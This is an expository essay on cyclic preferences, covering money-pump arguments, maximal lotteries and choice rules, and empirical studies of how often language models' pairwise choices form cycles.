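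The remaining rule is a lottery. It uses the margin of one option over another, which is the share of judges or criteria that favour the first minus the share that favour the second. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every option on the menu is at least zero. In symbols, for every option y,

Σ p(x) · m(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all options x on the menu, p(x) is the probability of picking x, and m(x, y) is the margin of x over y, which is negative if x loses.

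Suppose every win in the table has the same margin, m, and a lottery picks A, B or C with probability one third each. Against A, the lottery wins by m if it draws C, loses by m if it draws B, and ties if it draws A, so its expected margin is zero. By the same calculation, its expected margin is zero against B and C. Against A−, it wins with A and C and loses with B, so its expected margin is m/3. The lottery is therefore maximal.

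No maximal lottery on this menu can include A−. If a lottery gave A− a positive probability t, its expected margin against the equal lottery would be −tm/3, which is negative. Among lotteries on A, B and C alone, only the equal lottery is maximal.

When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B by 0.6, while B beats C and C beats A by 0.2 each. The lottery then picks C with probability 0.6, and A and B with probability 0.2 each. C gets the highest probability because A has the largest win and only C beats A.

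A maximal lottery always exists and is almost always unique (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*). If one option beats all the others, it gets probability 1. If every voter prefers one option to another, the less preferred option gets probability 0.

Simulations cited by Brandl and colleagues suggest that a system would need a rule for cycles more often when it has more options to choose from. With 15 voters and a standard model of political preferences, one option beat all the others in 98% of simulations with three options, but in only 59% of those with 50. The exact figures may not apply to draft replies, since the simulations modeled political preferences.

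### The rules that training produces

Few developers write a rule for how a language model should choose from a cyclic menu. The model learns to choose in training, and the usual method starts with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score each response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent cyclic preferences. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then C cannot score higher than A. A system that picks by score therefore has to go against at least one preference in the cycle.

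In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They invented three voters whose rankings of red, green and blue formed a cycle, generated 2,048 pairwise comparisons from them, and asked the model for its favourite colour. A copy trained with a reward model answered green every time, although a majority of the voters preferred another colour to green. The voters' rankings gave no reason to favour green, and the researchers attribute such results to chance in training. A copy trained towards the maximal lottery gave each colour about 33% of the time. The test used one-word answers and artificial data, so it shows which rule each method tends towards but not what a large commercial model would do.

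The second copy's training is related to Nash learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that do at least as well as any rival's when the two are compared. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Nash learning leads exactly to the maximal lottery if the prompt is fixed, the set of candidate responses is finite, and training doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. Developers usually do keep it close, so a real model would only approximate the lottery.

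*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) examines a weaker guarantee called Smith consistency, under which the trained model gives only responses from the top cycle. Several preference models used in such training do not provide even this guarantee. A model with this guarantee might still return A− from the menu above, because A− is in the top cycle.

### Steering by menu

The four rules agree whenever the menu has two options. Under any of them, someone who decides which of A, B and C go on the menu can therefore get any of the three chosen by leaving out the option that beats it. With an orderly ranking, they could get the second-best option chosen by leaving out the best, but could get the worst chosen only by leaving out both others.

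This does not necessarily leave anyone worse off. Suppose a travel site shows an assistant hotels A and B but not C, and the assistant books A. The assistant ranks C above A, but it also ranks B above C and A above B, so its ranking does not identify a hotel the user should have had instead. Nor has the user paid a fee for something they could have had for free. The site has decided which hotel the user gets, though, possibly because A pays it a higher commission. If A is also more expensive and the assistant's ranking leaves out price, the user is worse off in a way the ranking does not measure.

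Someone can sometimes steer the system's choice even when it sees all three options. The uncovered rule permits A, B and C, so the system still needs a way to pick one. If it takes the first permitted option on the list, whoever orders the list determines the choice. With a maximal lottery and equal margins, nobody can determine the result while all three options are present, but removing C raises A's chance from one third to certainty. Brandl and colleagues note that removing an option with no chance of selection leaves the other options' chances unchanged, so a menu setter gains nothing by removing A−.

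A supplier can also try to add options. Suppose the supplier of B also submits B−, a slightly worse copy that still beats C. The top cycle now contains A, B, B− and C, so a random draw from it picks one of the supplier's entries half the time, up from one third with B alone. The uncovered rule excludes B− because B covers it.

The maximal lottery gives more general protection. Brandl and colleagues prove that it is the only rule for choosing by lottery that meets two conditions. First, adding variants of an option never changes the chances of the other options, and the variants divide that option's chance in the same proportions as if they were the whole menu. Second, if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group would choose it too.

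Someone can also steer a model by choosing which options its training data compare. In another test by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of five invented voters preferred blue to red and two preferred red to blue. When the data covered only those two colours, the model trained with a reward model answered blue. The researchers then added green, which all five voters ranked below red. No voter changed their mind about red and blue, but the model now answered red. These preferences contain no cycle. The model trained towards the maximal lottery answered blue both times.

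### Pairs do not settle the choice from three

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow retells a story about a man who chooses steak over chicken, then switches to chicken when the waiter mentions that there is also fish. The man seems irrational because he violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gallow defines this as the principle that adding an option to the menu cannot make an impermissible choice permissible.

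Any chooser with cyclic preferences breaks this principle if it may pick any of A, B and C. If it may pick A, then adding B has made A permissible, because it had to pick C when the menu was only A and C. The same argument applies to picking B or C. The Maximization Rule obeys the principle only because it permits none of the three.

However, the principle assumes that the smaller choice is the same as the larger one with an option removed, and Gallow describes a case where this is doubtful. A player may take one of three boxes, and someone whose predictions are 80% reliable has already predicted which. If the prediction was box 1, there is $100 in box 2 and a bill for $100 in box 3. If it was box 2, the money is in box 3 and the bill in box 1. If it was box 3, the money is in box 1 and the bill in box 2.

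Suppose that only boxes 1 and 2 are available. The predictor probably expected one of these, and in either case box 2 is worth $100 more than box 1. There is a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected box 3, which would make box 2 worth $200 less than box 1. On average, box 2 is still worth $70 more. By the same reasoning, box 3 is better than box 2, and box 1 is better than box 3, so the pairwise choices form a cycle.

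These pairwise results do not determine which box to take when all three are available. The comparison of boxes 1 and 2 relied on box 3 being unlikely to have been predicted, and that no longer holds if the player might well take box 3. Gallow argues that the player does not violate the principle, given a better account of when one decision is part of a larger one. Gallow accepts that such a player can be exploited over a series of decisions, and compares this to a tragedy of the commons within one person.

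*Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* (1997) distinguishes two senses of "preference". A pairwise preference can mean a hypothetical choice between two things, and such choices can cycle even when they are rational. It can also mean a comparison of how much the chooser actually values the two things, and these comparisons cannot cycle.

A language model's behavioural preferences are of the first kind. A cycle in them describes what the model would choose from three different menus, which doesn't determine what it would choose from all the options together. To find out whether a system would ever return A− when A is available, a developer has to test it on menus that contain both, along with the rest of the cycle.

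### Pumps that are possible but never happen

A defender of the money-pump argument can accept all this and reply that it misses the point, because the argument concerns what would happen in some possible situation. Gustafsson explicitly assumes that if certain preferences would force a chooser to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Otherwise a chooser could be rational merely because it was lucky enough never to meet a trader. By this standard, a developer who limits a system to one choice changes its circumstances without making its preferences any less irrational.

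The reply assumes that the pump is possible for the preferences in question, and Gustafsson says that this is a substantial assumption. He discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. For this person, staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, so one could treat "home when the alternative is Rome" as a separate outcome. But nobody could offer a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, so a trader could not build the pump. Gustafsson answers that the person may reasonably care about cowardice but not about the menu itself. A choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward is possible, so the pump is too.

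Three draft replies raise no such difficulty, since a trader could offer them in any order to a chooser that had the same ranking and could trade. The one-shot chooser is protected by how people use it, not by its ranking. The reply is therefore right about the ranking, but it doesn't show that the system will lose anything, or that anyone could make it lose something while it stays a one-shot chooser with a rule that rejects A−.

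The distinction matters less if the system is easy to redeploy. A developer can take a model that picks between drafts and build it into an agent that shops, and a money pump that the ranking allowed only in theory could then be run on the system. Someone would still have to run it. Gustafsson mentions Etchart's suggestion that competition between exploiters would lower the price they could charge. He replies that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit, but their victims would still lose their money.

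### Whether advanced AI must avoid exploitation

Stephen Omohundro sketched, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, an argument that uses the money pump to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. It starts from expected utility theory, under which a chooser should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. A chooser can be described as following this theory if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, one of which rules out cycles. According to the argument, anyone can exploit a system that violates these axioms, and being exploitable interferes with competence. Since developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, those systems will come to behave as if they maximised expected utility.

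Money pumps may not support all the axioms, which leaves a gap in this argument. Gustafsson finds a full money-pump argument for three of the four axioms he discusses, but only something close to one for the fourth, which concerns very small risks. This gap does not make cyclic preferences easier to defend, since the money pumps against them are among the strongest.

A more relevant objection is that a vulnerability does no harm if nobody exploits it. To exploit a system's cyclic preferences, someone has to know them, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods the system cares about. Such a person often has easier methods, such as giving the system false information, which also work on systems without cyclic preferences. Making a system immune to money pumps therefore removes only one way to exploit it.

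Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into other abilities, such as better financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility exactly, over detailed descriptions of the world, requires more computation than any real system could do. A system that helped to design its own successor might also have a reason to keep the cycle, because removing it would mean dropping one of its preferences, say the one for C over A. A successor that preferred A to C would pay to exchange C for A, which the first system would see as paying for something worse.

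Many company boards keep deciding by majority vote even though it can produce cyclic preferences, and their companies survive in competitive markets. Either traders seldom exploit those cycles or voting has benefits that outweigh the losses. This is weak evidence about AI, because a board meets a few times a year and its members can notice when they are repeating a cycle, while a program may face thousands of offers a day.

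These objections still allow a more modest prediction, that developers and competition will push systems away from exploitable behaviour in the situations those systems are likely to meet, and most strongly where someone is likely to try to exploit them. For a system that makes one choice per query, those situations contain no series of trades, so its cycles cause it no losses and there is little such pressure to remove them. The pressure would instead be on the choice rule, because a system that sometimes returned A− when A was on the menu would do visibly worse than its competitors.

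Such a system might therefore learn to reject options that are plainly worse than others while its ranking stays cyclic. Training on scores could still remove the cycles for unrelated reasons. But a developer who later gives the same model a budget and a series of offers cannot assume that its good record on single choices is evidence of a ranking without cycles.

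## Whether a single choice from a cycle is already irrational

In 2013, Gustafsson argued that cyclic preferences are irrational even when nobody trades anything. As Levy explains it, the money in a money pump is only a vivid way of showing what is wrong with the preferences, so one can leave it out. Suppose the head of department offers Mr. S. all three jobs at once. Mr. S. makes one choice and pays no bribes, but whichever job he picks, he prefers one that he turned down.

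Gustafsson refers to a 1964 version of this argument by Gordon Tullock, in which someone with cyclic preferences would regret any choice from the three options. The 2013 paper also claimed that anyone who accepts the money pump with successive trades has to accept this argument too.

### The argument step by step

1. A chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. It could face a choice in which A, B and C are all available and it has to pick one.
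3. It would still have the same pairwise preferences in that choice.
4. Therefore, whichever option it picked, it would prefer another that it could have had.
5. It is irrational to choose an option when one prefers another available option.
6. If preferences would force a chooser to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.
7. Therefore, cyclic preferences are irrational.

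Gustafsson calls step 5 the non-dominated choice principle. He holds that the money pump also relies on it, because the chooser who pays for A− goes wrong by acting against its own preference. If so, the argument doesn't need the trades. The usual objections, that a chooser could avoid the loss by foreseeing later offers or keeping to a plan, don't apply to one that acts only once.

This argument challenges one-shot choosers more directly than the money pump does, because it doesn't require them to hold an item, pay a fee or make a second choice. If it is sound, a system acts irrationally every time it picks one of three drafts that it ranks in a cycle.

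Levy compares the argument to what the philosopher David Lewis wrote about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to whoever accepts them all. People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability are vulnerable to such bets. Lewis thought this vulnerability mattered because it showed that the person held two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. He was not concerned about the money, since there are few dishonest bookmakers and people can refuse to deal with them.

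A contradiction is harder to find in cyclic preferences. Mr. S. prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but he does not also prefer B to A. In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper (2014) derives a contradiction by assuming that his preferences are transitive. If he prefers B to C and C to A, he must then prefer B to A, which conflicts with his preference for A over B. But a defender of cyclic preferences denies that preferences have to be transitive, and without that assumption the argument depends on step 5.

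### Do preferences over pairs settle a choice among three?

Levy objects to step 3. Gustafsson had considered the objection that we do not know what Mr. S. would choose from all three jobs. He answered that we do not need to know, because we can stipulate that Mr. S. has to choose something, and whatever he chooses, he prefers another job. Levy replies that the stipulation guarantees only that Mr. S. will choose, not what he will prefer when he does. His preferences between pairs of jobs show that he is dissatisfied with his choice from all three only if he keeps those preferences when all three are available.

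Preferences between pairs of options don't always carry over to a choice among all of them. Levy uses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, the traveller discussed earlier, who thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. If he can choose among home, Rome and mountaineering, he may happily go to Rome, because that would seem cultured rather than cowardly. He prefers home to Rome when those are the only options, but he need not regret passing up home here, because staying would now look cowardly.

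Treating "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" as different options would remove Maurice's cycle, but Levy agrees with Broome that this approach cannot explain away every cycle. Levy therefore considers a chooser that really does prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that sees no difference that matters between getting C instead of A and getting C instead of B. Even so, the chooser may regard C differently when A and B are both available. It can then pick A from the three without preferring C to A in that choice.

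On this basis Levy rebuilds the two standard objections to money pumps. The first was that people rarely meet anyone who would run a money pump on them. Levy argues instead that preferences often depend on what else is available, so a cycle over pairs seldom forces anyone into a choice they find unsatisfactory. The second was that a chooser could avoid the pump by planning ahead. In Levy's version, a chooser can adopt a procedure for choosing from three options that does not depend on its preferences over pairs, such as picking at random. Levy does not claim that this makes the chooser rational, only that Gustafsson has not shown what is wrong with it.

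The point about rarity is weak, because step 6 requires only that the preferences cause trouble in some possible situation. The gap at step 3 is more serious, because it limits the argument to choosers whose pairwise preferences still hold when all the options are available. The argument doesn't apply to choosers whose preferences change with the menu.

A system can be either sort, depending on how its developer built it. The system described earlier that judges answers by accuracy, brevity and tone ranks A and B the same way whether or not C is available. It therefore has all three preferences when all three answers are available, and Levy's reply does not help it.

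A language model that reads all three answers together might judge them differently than it does in pairs. A developer could test this by showing the model all three and asking, for each pair, which it would rather return. If its choices still form a cycle, step 3 is true of that model. The developer can't establish this with queries that show only two answers at a time.

Levy also describes the assumption behind step 3 as a form of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Under this axiom, someone who chooses A over B in any situation may never choose B when A is available. Levy adds that a weaker principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, would be enough for Gustafsson's argument. Gallow's three-box example is one reason to doubt that this weaker principle applies to every such choice.

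### Does a cycle require more than one choice?

Piper agrees with Gustafsson that cyclic preferences are irrational and that losing money is not what makes them so. But Piper denies that a single choice can involve a cycle.

Suppose Mr. S. has never compared the jobs before. Piper argues that when he picks one, only that choice determines what he prefers, so the job he picks is the one he prefers most. He might rank the other two, be indifferent between them, or be indifferent among all three. None of these orderings is cyclic. If he already prefers C to A when he picks A, an earlier choice must have established that preference, so the example is no longer about a single choice.

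Piper therefore accuses Gustafsson of a false analogy. A person whose comparisons of pairs are transitive could have produced the same ranking in a single act. Gustafsson assumes the same of comparisons that form a cycle. Piper considers this impossible if preferences are whatever a person's choices reveal, and highly improbable even if they are not.

Piper's main argument depends on revealed preference theory, the idea that choices settle preferences. Piper rejects the theory elsewhere but uses it here because it was accepted by Davidson and colleagues, who also suggested treating preferences as lasting dispositions. However, a disposition can exist before anything reveals it. A glass is fragile even if nobody has ever dropped it, and Mr. S. could likewise prefer C to A without ever having chosen between them.

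Software can have such dispositions too. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay the same from one query to the next. Suppose a developer runs many copies of a model at once, gives each copy one pair of drafts, and finds that the copies mostly pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. The model then has cyclic preferences in the behavioural sense, although no copy has chosen more than once. A system that chooses only once can therefore have cyclic preferences, because they do not depend on a history of choices. Piper is right, though, that a single output could not reveal the cycle to an observer.

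Piper also defends the two objections that Gustafsson dismisses. Frederic Schick proposed that Mr. S. could notice the pattern in his past choices and stop. Edward McClennen proposed that he could decide in advance what to do and keep to it. Piper thinks both responses get rid of the cycle, and argues that an agent unable to remember the past and plan accordingly is incapable of rational choice. By this standard, a one-shot chooser would be neither rational nor irrational, because it carries nothing over from one choice to the next. But the standard seems too demanding. Someone with severe amnesia who picks the cheaper of two identical train tickets has made a rational choice, even if they remember no earlier purchases and plan no later ones.

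The philosopher Isaac Levi took almost the opposite view to Piper's. His view concerns pragmatic arguments, which criticise a person's attitudes by showing what acting on them would lead to. According to Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, Levi accepted such arguments when they concern a single time but rejected all those that concern a series of choices. Rabinowicz disagrees with him. If Levi was right, the standard money pump fails, and critics of cyclic preferences would need an argument like Gustafsson's.

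### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou objects that step 5, which forbids choosing an option when one prefers another available option, begs the question. People who think cyclic preferences can be rational already know that for every option in a cycle, the chooser prefers another, and they think the chooser may pick one anyway. Only someone who already considers cyclic preferences irrational would accept step 5.

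Andreou makes this objection to the money-pump argument itself, when people take it to rest on the principle that one should not make choices that lead to a dispreferred option. That principle already implies that no choice from the cycle is satisfactory, so the trades are a complicated distraction. Gustafsson also thought the trades were unnecessary and concluded that the shorter argument was better, but Andreou concludes that the money-pump argument needs a less controversial starting point.

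Gustafsson's later book has a more promising principle, that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. A defender of cyclic preferences can accept this principle, because it forbids choosing A− when A is free but not choosing B when A is available. However, it undermines the claim that the two arguments are either both sound or both unsound. A chooser that picks A, B or C from the full menu pays for nothing, so its choice does not violate the newer principle. The money pump could therefore be a sound argument against cyclic preferences even if the single-choice argument is not.

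The book also gives a reason to doubt step 5. Gustafsson argues that ending up with a worse version of something one could have had is not always a sign of irrationality. If it were, clearly rational preferences would count as irrational in some cases with an infinite series of trades.

Step 5 has a similar problem with infinite menus. Suppose someone may choose any whole number of dollars, with no upper limit, and prefers more money to less. That preference is orderly, but whatever amount they choose, they prefer a larger one. Steps 5 and 6 together would therefore make it irrational to prefer more money to less. Gustafsson could limit step 5 to finite menus, which are the only ones a program is likely to receive. But he would then have to explain why preferring another option to whichever one is chosen shows a fault in the chooser's preferences when the menu is finite but not when it is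 infinite.

Andreou also questions step 6, which infers irrational preferences from a forbidden choice. That inference assumes that a perfectly rational chooser never faces a situation in which every option is forbidden. Some philosophers think such dilemmas are possible. If they are, proving that a cyclic chooser had no permissible option would not show that its preferences were irrational.

### What Ahmed's defence needs

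*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) defends cyclic preferences by appealing to self-regulation, described earlier. According to Gustafsson, a self-regulating chooser avoids moves that might lead to a result it would not pick directly.

Ahmed's policy covers a series of choices, but it can't guide a chooser that has no acceptable option in a single choice from the cycle. If step 5 is correct, every option in a direct choice among A, A−, B and C is unacceptable, so the policy gives the chooser no reason to avoid one more than another. If the chooser uses the uncovered rule instead, only A− is unacceptable, and the policy can guide the choice. Ahmed's defence therefore works only if Gustafsson's single-choice argument fails.

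Ahmed also answers Gustafsson's objection that refusing the opening offer in the Upfront Money Pump is still irrational. Ahmed's principle is that, at each point, the chooser should take its later choices as fixed and pick a move whose result it would also pick from the results of all available plans. Gustafsson replies that this principle restates self-regulation, so it assumes what Ahmed needs to show. He adds that the principle is compatible with backward induction when preferences follow expected utility theory. Its plausibility in ordinary cases is therefore not much evidence that it also holds for cyclic preferences, where the principle and backward induction can conflict.

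### What is wrong when nothing is traded

Suppose a system ranks three drafts in a cycle and returns one of them, and its choice rule would reject A− if A− were on the menu. One might object that the system loses something, that it acts against a preference, or that it has no stable reason for its output. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

Nobody has paid a fee, and the draft is no worse than it would have been if the system had ranked the three differently. Acting against a preference also doesn't necessarily mean getting something worse. Andreou argues in *Better than* that even if rational preferences can be cyclic, we should still presume that "better than" cannot be.

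If that is right, a cycle does show a fault in a system whose job is to judge quality, because its three verdicts cannot all be true. If the real order of the drafts, from best to worst, is A, B, C, the system is wrong only in putting C above A. If the real order is A, C, B, it is wrong about two of the three pairs.

Neither a tie-breaking rule nor a random pick corrects these mistakes, and a random pick misses the best draft two times in three. The user may then get an inferior draft, but this loss comes from poor judgement, which can also occur without a cycle. For example, a system that ranked the drafts C, B, A when the real order was A, B, C would have no cycle but would be wrong about every pair.

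The charge that the system acts against its own preference does not depend on any trade, so it applies even to a single choice, as long as the system's pairwise preferences hold when all three drafts are available. A rule such as "return the first draft on the list" doesn't avoid the charge, because the system still returns draft A while preferring draft C.

Picking at random is a better answer. If every win in the cycle has the same margin, an equal lottery over A, B and C has an expected margin of zero against each of them, and therefore against any other lottery over the three. A chooser that compares lotteries by expected margin then prefers nothing available to the equal lottery, so choosing it complies with step 5.

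Gustafsson could stipulate that the chooser must name an option without randomising, but a program can almost always use a random number. If the program draws B, it will still prefer A to B, but it could act on that preference only by choosing again, which a one-shot chooser does not do.

This answer depends on how the chooser values lotteries, which the preferences among A, B and C do not determine. If those preferences come from adding up the verdicts of several judges or criteria, a developer can build a system that compares lotteries by averaging the margins. For a person who simply has the three preferences, this way of comparing lotteries is an extra assumption.

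According to Levy, Gustafsson thinks that preferences are meant to produce a stable choice and that cyclic preferences fail to do so. A tie-breaking rule, unlike a random pick, can make the output stable in the sense that the same drafts in the same order always give the same result. But a draft's place on a list is not a reason to think it better than the others.

The same is true when a system picks between two drafts it considers equally good, and few people would object to that. Unlike in a tie, though, a system choosing from a cycle always prefers some other draft to the one it picks.

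This matters when someone has to justify the result. Suppose a city council uses such a system to award a contract, and it picks bid A. The company that submitted bid C can point out that the system rates C above A. If the system had picked C, the company behind B could make the same complaint, and if it had picked B, the company behind A could. The council could answer a complaint about favouritism by announcing a lottery in advance, which would give all three companies an equal chance, but it still couldn't explain why the winning bid deserved the contract.

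If the council has to give such an explanation, it needs to change how it compares the bids, for instance by deciding that cost outweighs the other criteria. It would then have a reason for its choice but would no longer be choosing from a cycle. A company that sends a customer one of three good replies rarely has to explain why it did not send another, so it can keep the cycle and pick at random.

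## How often language models' choices cycle

A firm needs a rule for choosing from cycles only if its system's preferences contain cycles. To test a language model for cycles, researchers ask it to choose between two options at a time. They put each pair in a separate prompt so that the model can't see its earlier answers and make its later answers consistent with them.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they described two events, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Such answers can be drawn as a graph with a point for each option and an arrow from the preferred option in each pair to the other. A cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to where it started.

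The simplest measure is the share of triples (sets of three options) that form a cycle. Without ties, the three choices within a triple can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. The number of triples rises quickly with the number of options. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The 500 events used by Mazeika and colleagues make more than 20 million triples, so they checked a random sample.

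### Order, wording and chance

Asking a model to choose between pairs of options can produce a cycle even when the model has no cyclic preferences. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the prompts list A before B, B before C, and C before A, its choices form a cycle although it has no preference among the three. Asking each question in both orders solves this problem, because the model then picks each option in a pair half the time, which the researcher records as a tie.

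*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes a more exact correction. For each pair, the researchers measure how strongly the model leans towards answering "A" before and after they swap the two options, and take half the difference. This cancels the advantage of the label or position, which is the same both times, and keeps the preference, which changes sign when the options are swapped.

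The wording of the question can also create a cycle. A model might rank the options consistently within each of three wordings but differently across them. If the three rankings match the pattern of accuracy, brevity and tone described earlier, pooling the answers produces a majority cycle. Researchers can check for this by analysing each wording separately.

Chance is harder to remove, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose it picks A over B, B over C, and A over C, each 60% of the time. Its preferences contain no cycle, since it picks A over C more often than not. But if a researcher asks each question only once, the three answers form a cycle 24% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. Asking each question many times gives a better estimate of each percentage, but the researcher then needs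 a definition of transitivity that applies to percentages.

### Transitivity for choices that vary

Let p(A, B) be the probability that the model picks A when the options are A and B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if p(A, B) ≥ ½ and p(B, C) ≥ ½, then p(A, C) ≥ ½.

"Stochastic" means involving chance. A model fails this test if it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time, so the test detects cyclic preferences in the behavioural sense used so far.

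Strong stochastic transitivity asks for more:

if p(A, B) ≥ ½ and p(B, C) ≥ ½, then p(A, C) ≥ max(p(A, B), p(B, C)).

If A ranks above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the largest of the three, so the model should choose A over C at least as reliably as it chooses A over B or B over C. This holds if each option has a fixed score and the model adds to each score an independent random error from the same distribution.

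A mixture of rankings allows the model to use a different ranking each time it answers, as long as each ranking is transitive. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The probability of picking A over C must therefore be at least as high as the probability that the first two both hold, which gives

p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) ≤ 1.

The tests can give different results for the same model:

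| p(A, B) | p(B, C) | p(A, C) | Weak transitivity | Mixture of rankings | Strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the last two rows contain a cycle. In the row with thirds, the model could be using three non-cyclic rankings, each a third of the time. No mixture of rankings can explain the last row, because under a mixture, the three choices in a cycle cannot all occur more than two thirds of the time.

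### Cycles are rare in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, asking about each pair in both orders. The probability that a sampled triple formed a cycle fell sharply as models scored higher on a general-knowledge test, and was below 1% for the largest. *AI Revealed Preferences* found the same trend.

They also fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The function gives every event a score, and a higher score predicts that the model will prefer that event. The scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

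A rate below 1% is far below the 25% that random answers would give. But many of the events were easy to rank, since the list included both receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Three drafts of the same email are much closer in quality, so a model choosing between them may be nearly indifferent, and small influences on its answers could then produce more cycles.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) used options that are harder to rank, drawn from five sets of gambles in experiments on people. In one set, the first gamble offers a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, the next an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. As with the lumps of sugar, someone might ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but prefer the last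 gamble to the first because that difference in odds is larger. Their preferences would then form a cycle.

The researchers tested ten versions of Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each model chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, in each of six formats, which made 60,000 choices in all. For each combination of model, format and set of gambles, the researchers tested how well the choices fit weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of rankings. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another.

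Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten of these were against the mixture of rankings, which a model can fail without having cyclic preferences. The other was against weak stochastic transitivity, so the study found one clear case of cyclic preferences in 300 tests. It came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that also accounted for most of the other failures.

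All 11 failures came from chat or instruct versions, which have had extra training to follow instructions. Song and colleagues suggest that this training may have caused the failures, but the versions without it may have passed because their preferences were weaker. A model can pass both tests without having a ranking. One that answered at random, or always picked the first gamble, would pass because it would choose each gamble about half the time across the two orders.

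### Consistent about content, sensitive to presentation

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. The study selected from models available in June 2026 and excluded "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

The researchers checked whether a model that preferred one portfolio to a second, and the second to a third, also preferred the first to the third. Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always did. Seven others did in 95.7% to 99.4% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did in 85.7%. Haiku's rate may partly reflect chance, because the researchers had to estimate its preferences from repeated answers, whereas they could read the open models' exact internal scores.

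Failure rates in this study are not directly comparable with the share of all triples that are cyclic. The test includes only triples in which the model has chosen A over B and B over C, so random answers would fail half the time.

When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models also favoured it every time. But labels affected some choices even though they should not matter. When the researchers gave two identical portfolios different labels, several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B, almost always picked the same label. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but a similar one could decide a choice between two that are nearly equal.

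The researchers also added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the other two. This changed how the models compared the original pair, though it should not have. For Gemma 4 31B, the average score corresponds to the odds between the original two changing by a factor of about 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most stable of the twelve models, the odds changed by about 17%. These shifts mostly affected how strongly a model preferred one portfolio rather than which one it preferred, so they would change its choice only when it was nearly indifferent.

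The low rate of cycles is compatible with the strong effect of presentation because the researchers corrected for position before looking for cycles. A firm that asks a model once, with the options in one order, doesn't make that correction. Its system might show few cycles by the researchers' measure and still return whichever of two similar options came first.

### Inconsistencies that one ranking does not explain

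The remaining inconsistencies could be random errors around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested this idea on seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which US city had more people, which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged every pair in four wordings and both orders.

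They measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For three items i, j and k, listed from the highest average win rate to the lowest, the shortfall is

max(0, max(p(i, j), p(j, k)) − p(i, k)).

If a model picks i over j 90% of the time, j over k 80% of the time and i over k 70% of the time, the shortfall is 0.2. The researchers averaged this shortfall over all triples. Chance alone would cause some shortfall, so they also simulated answers from a single ranking with independent random errors and compared the two averages.

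The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in all 27 reported combinations of model and task, even with the wording and order held fixed. The excess varied greatly, though. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was 0.02 percentage points, too small to matter in practice. For OLMo 3 7B on the pedestrians it was about nine percentage points.

Some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

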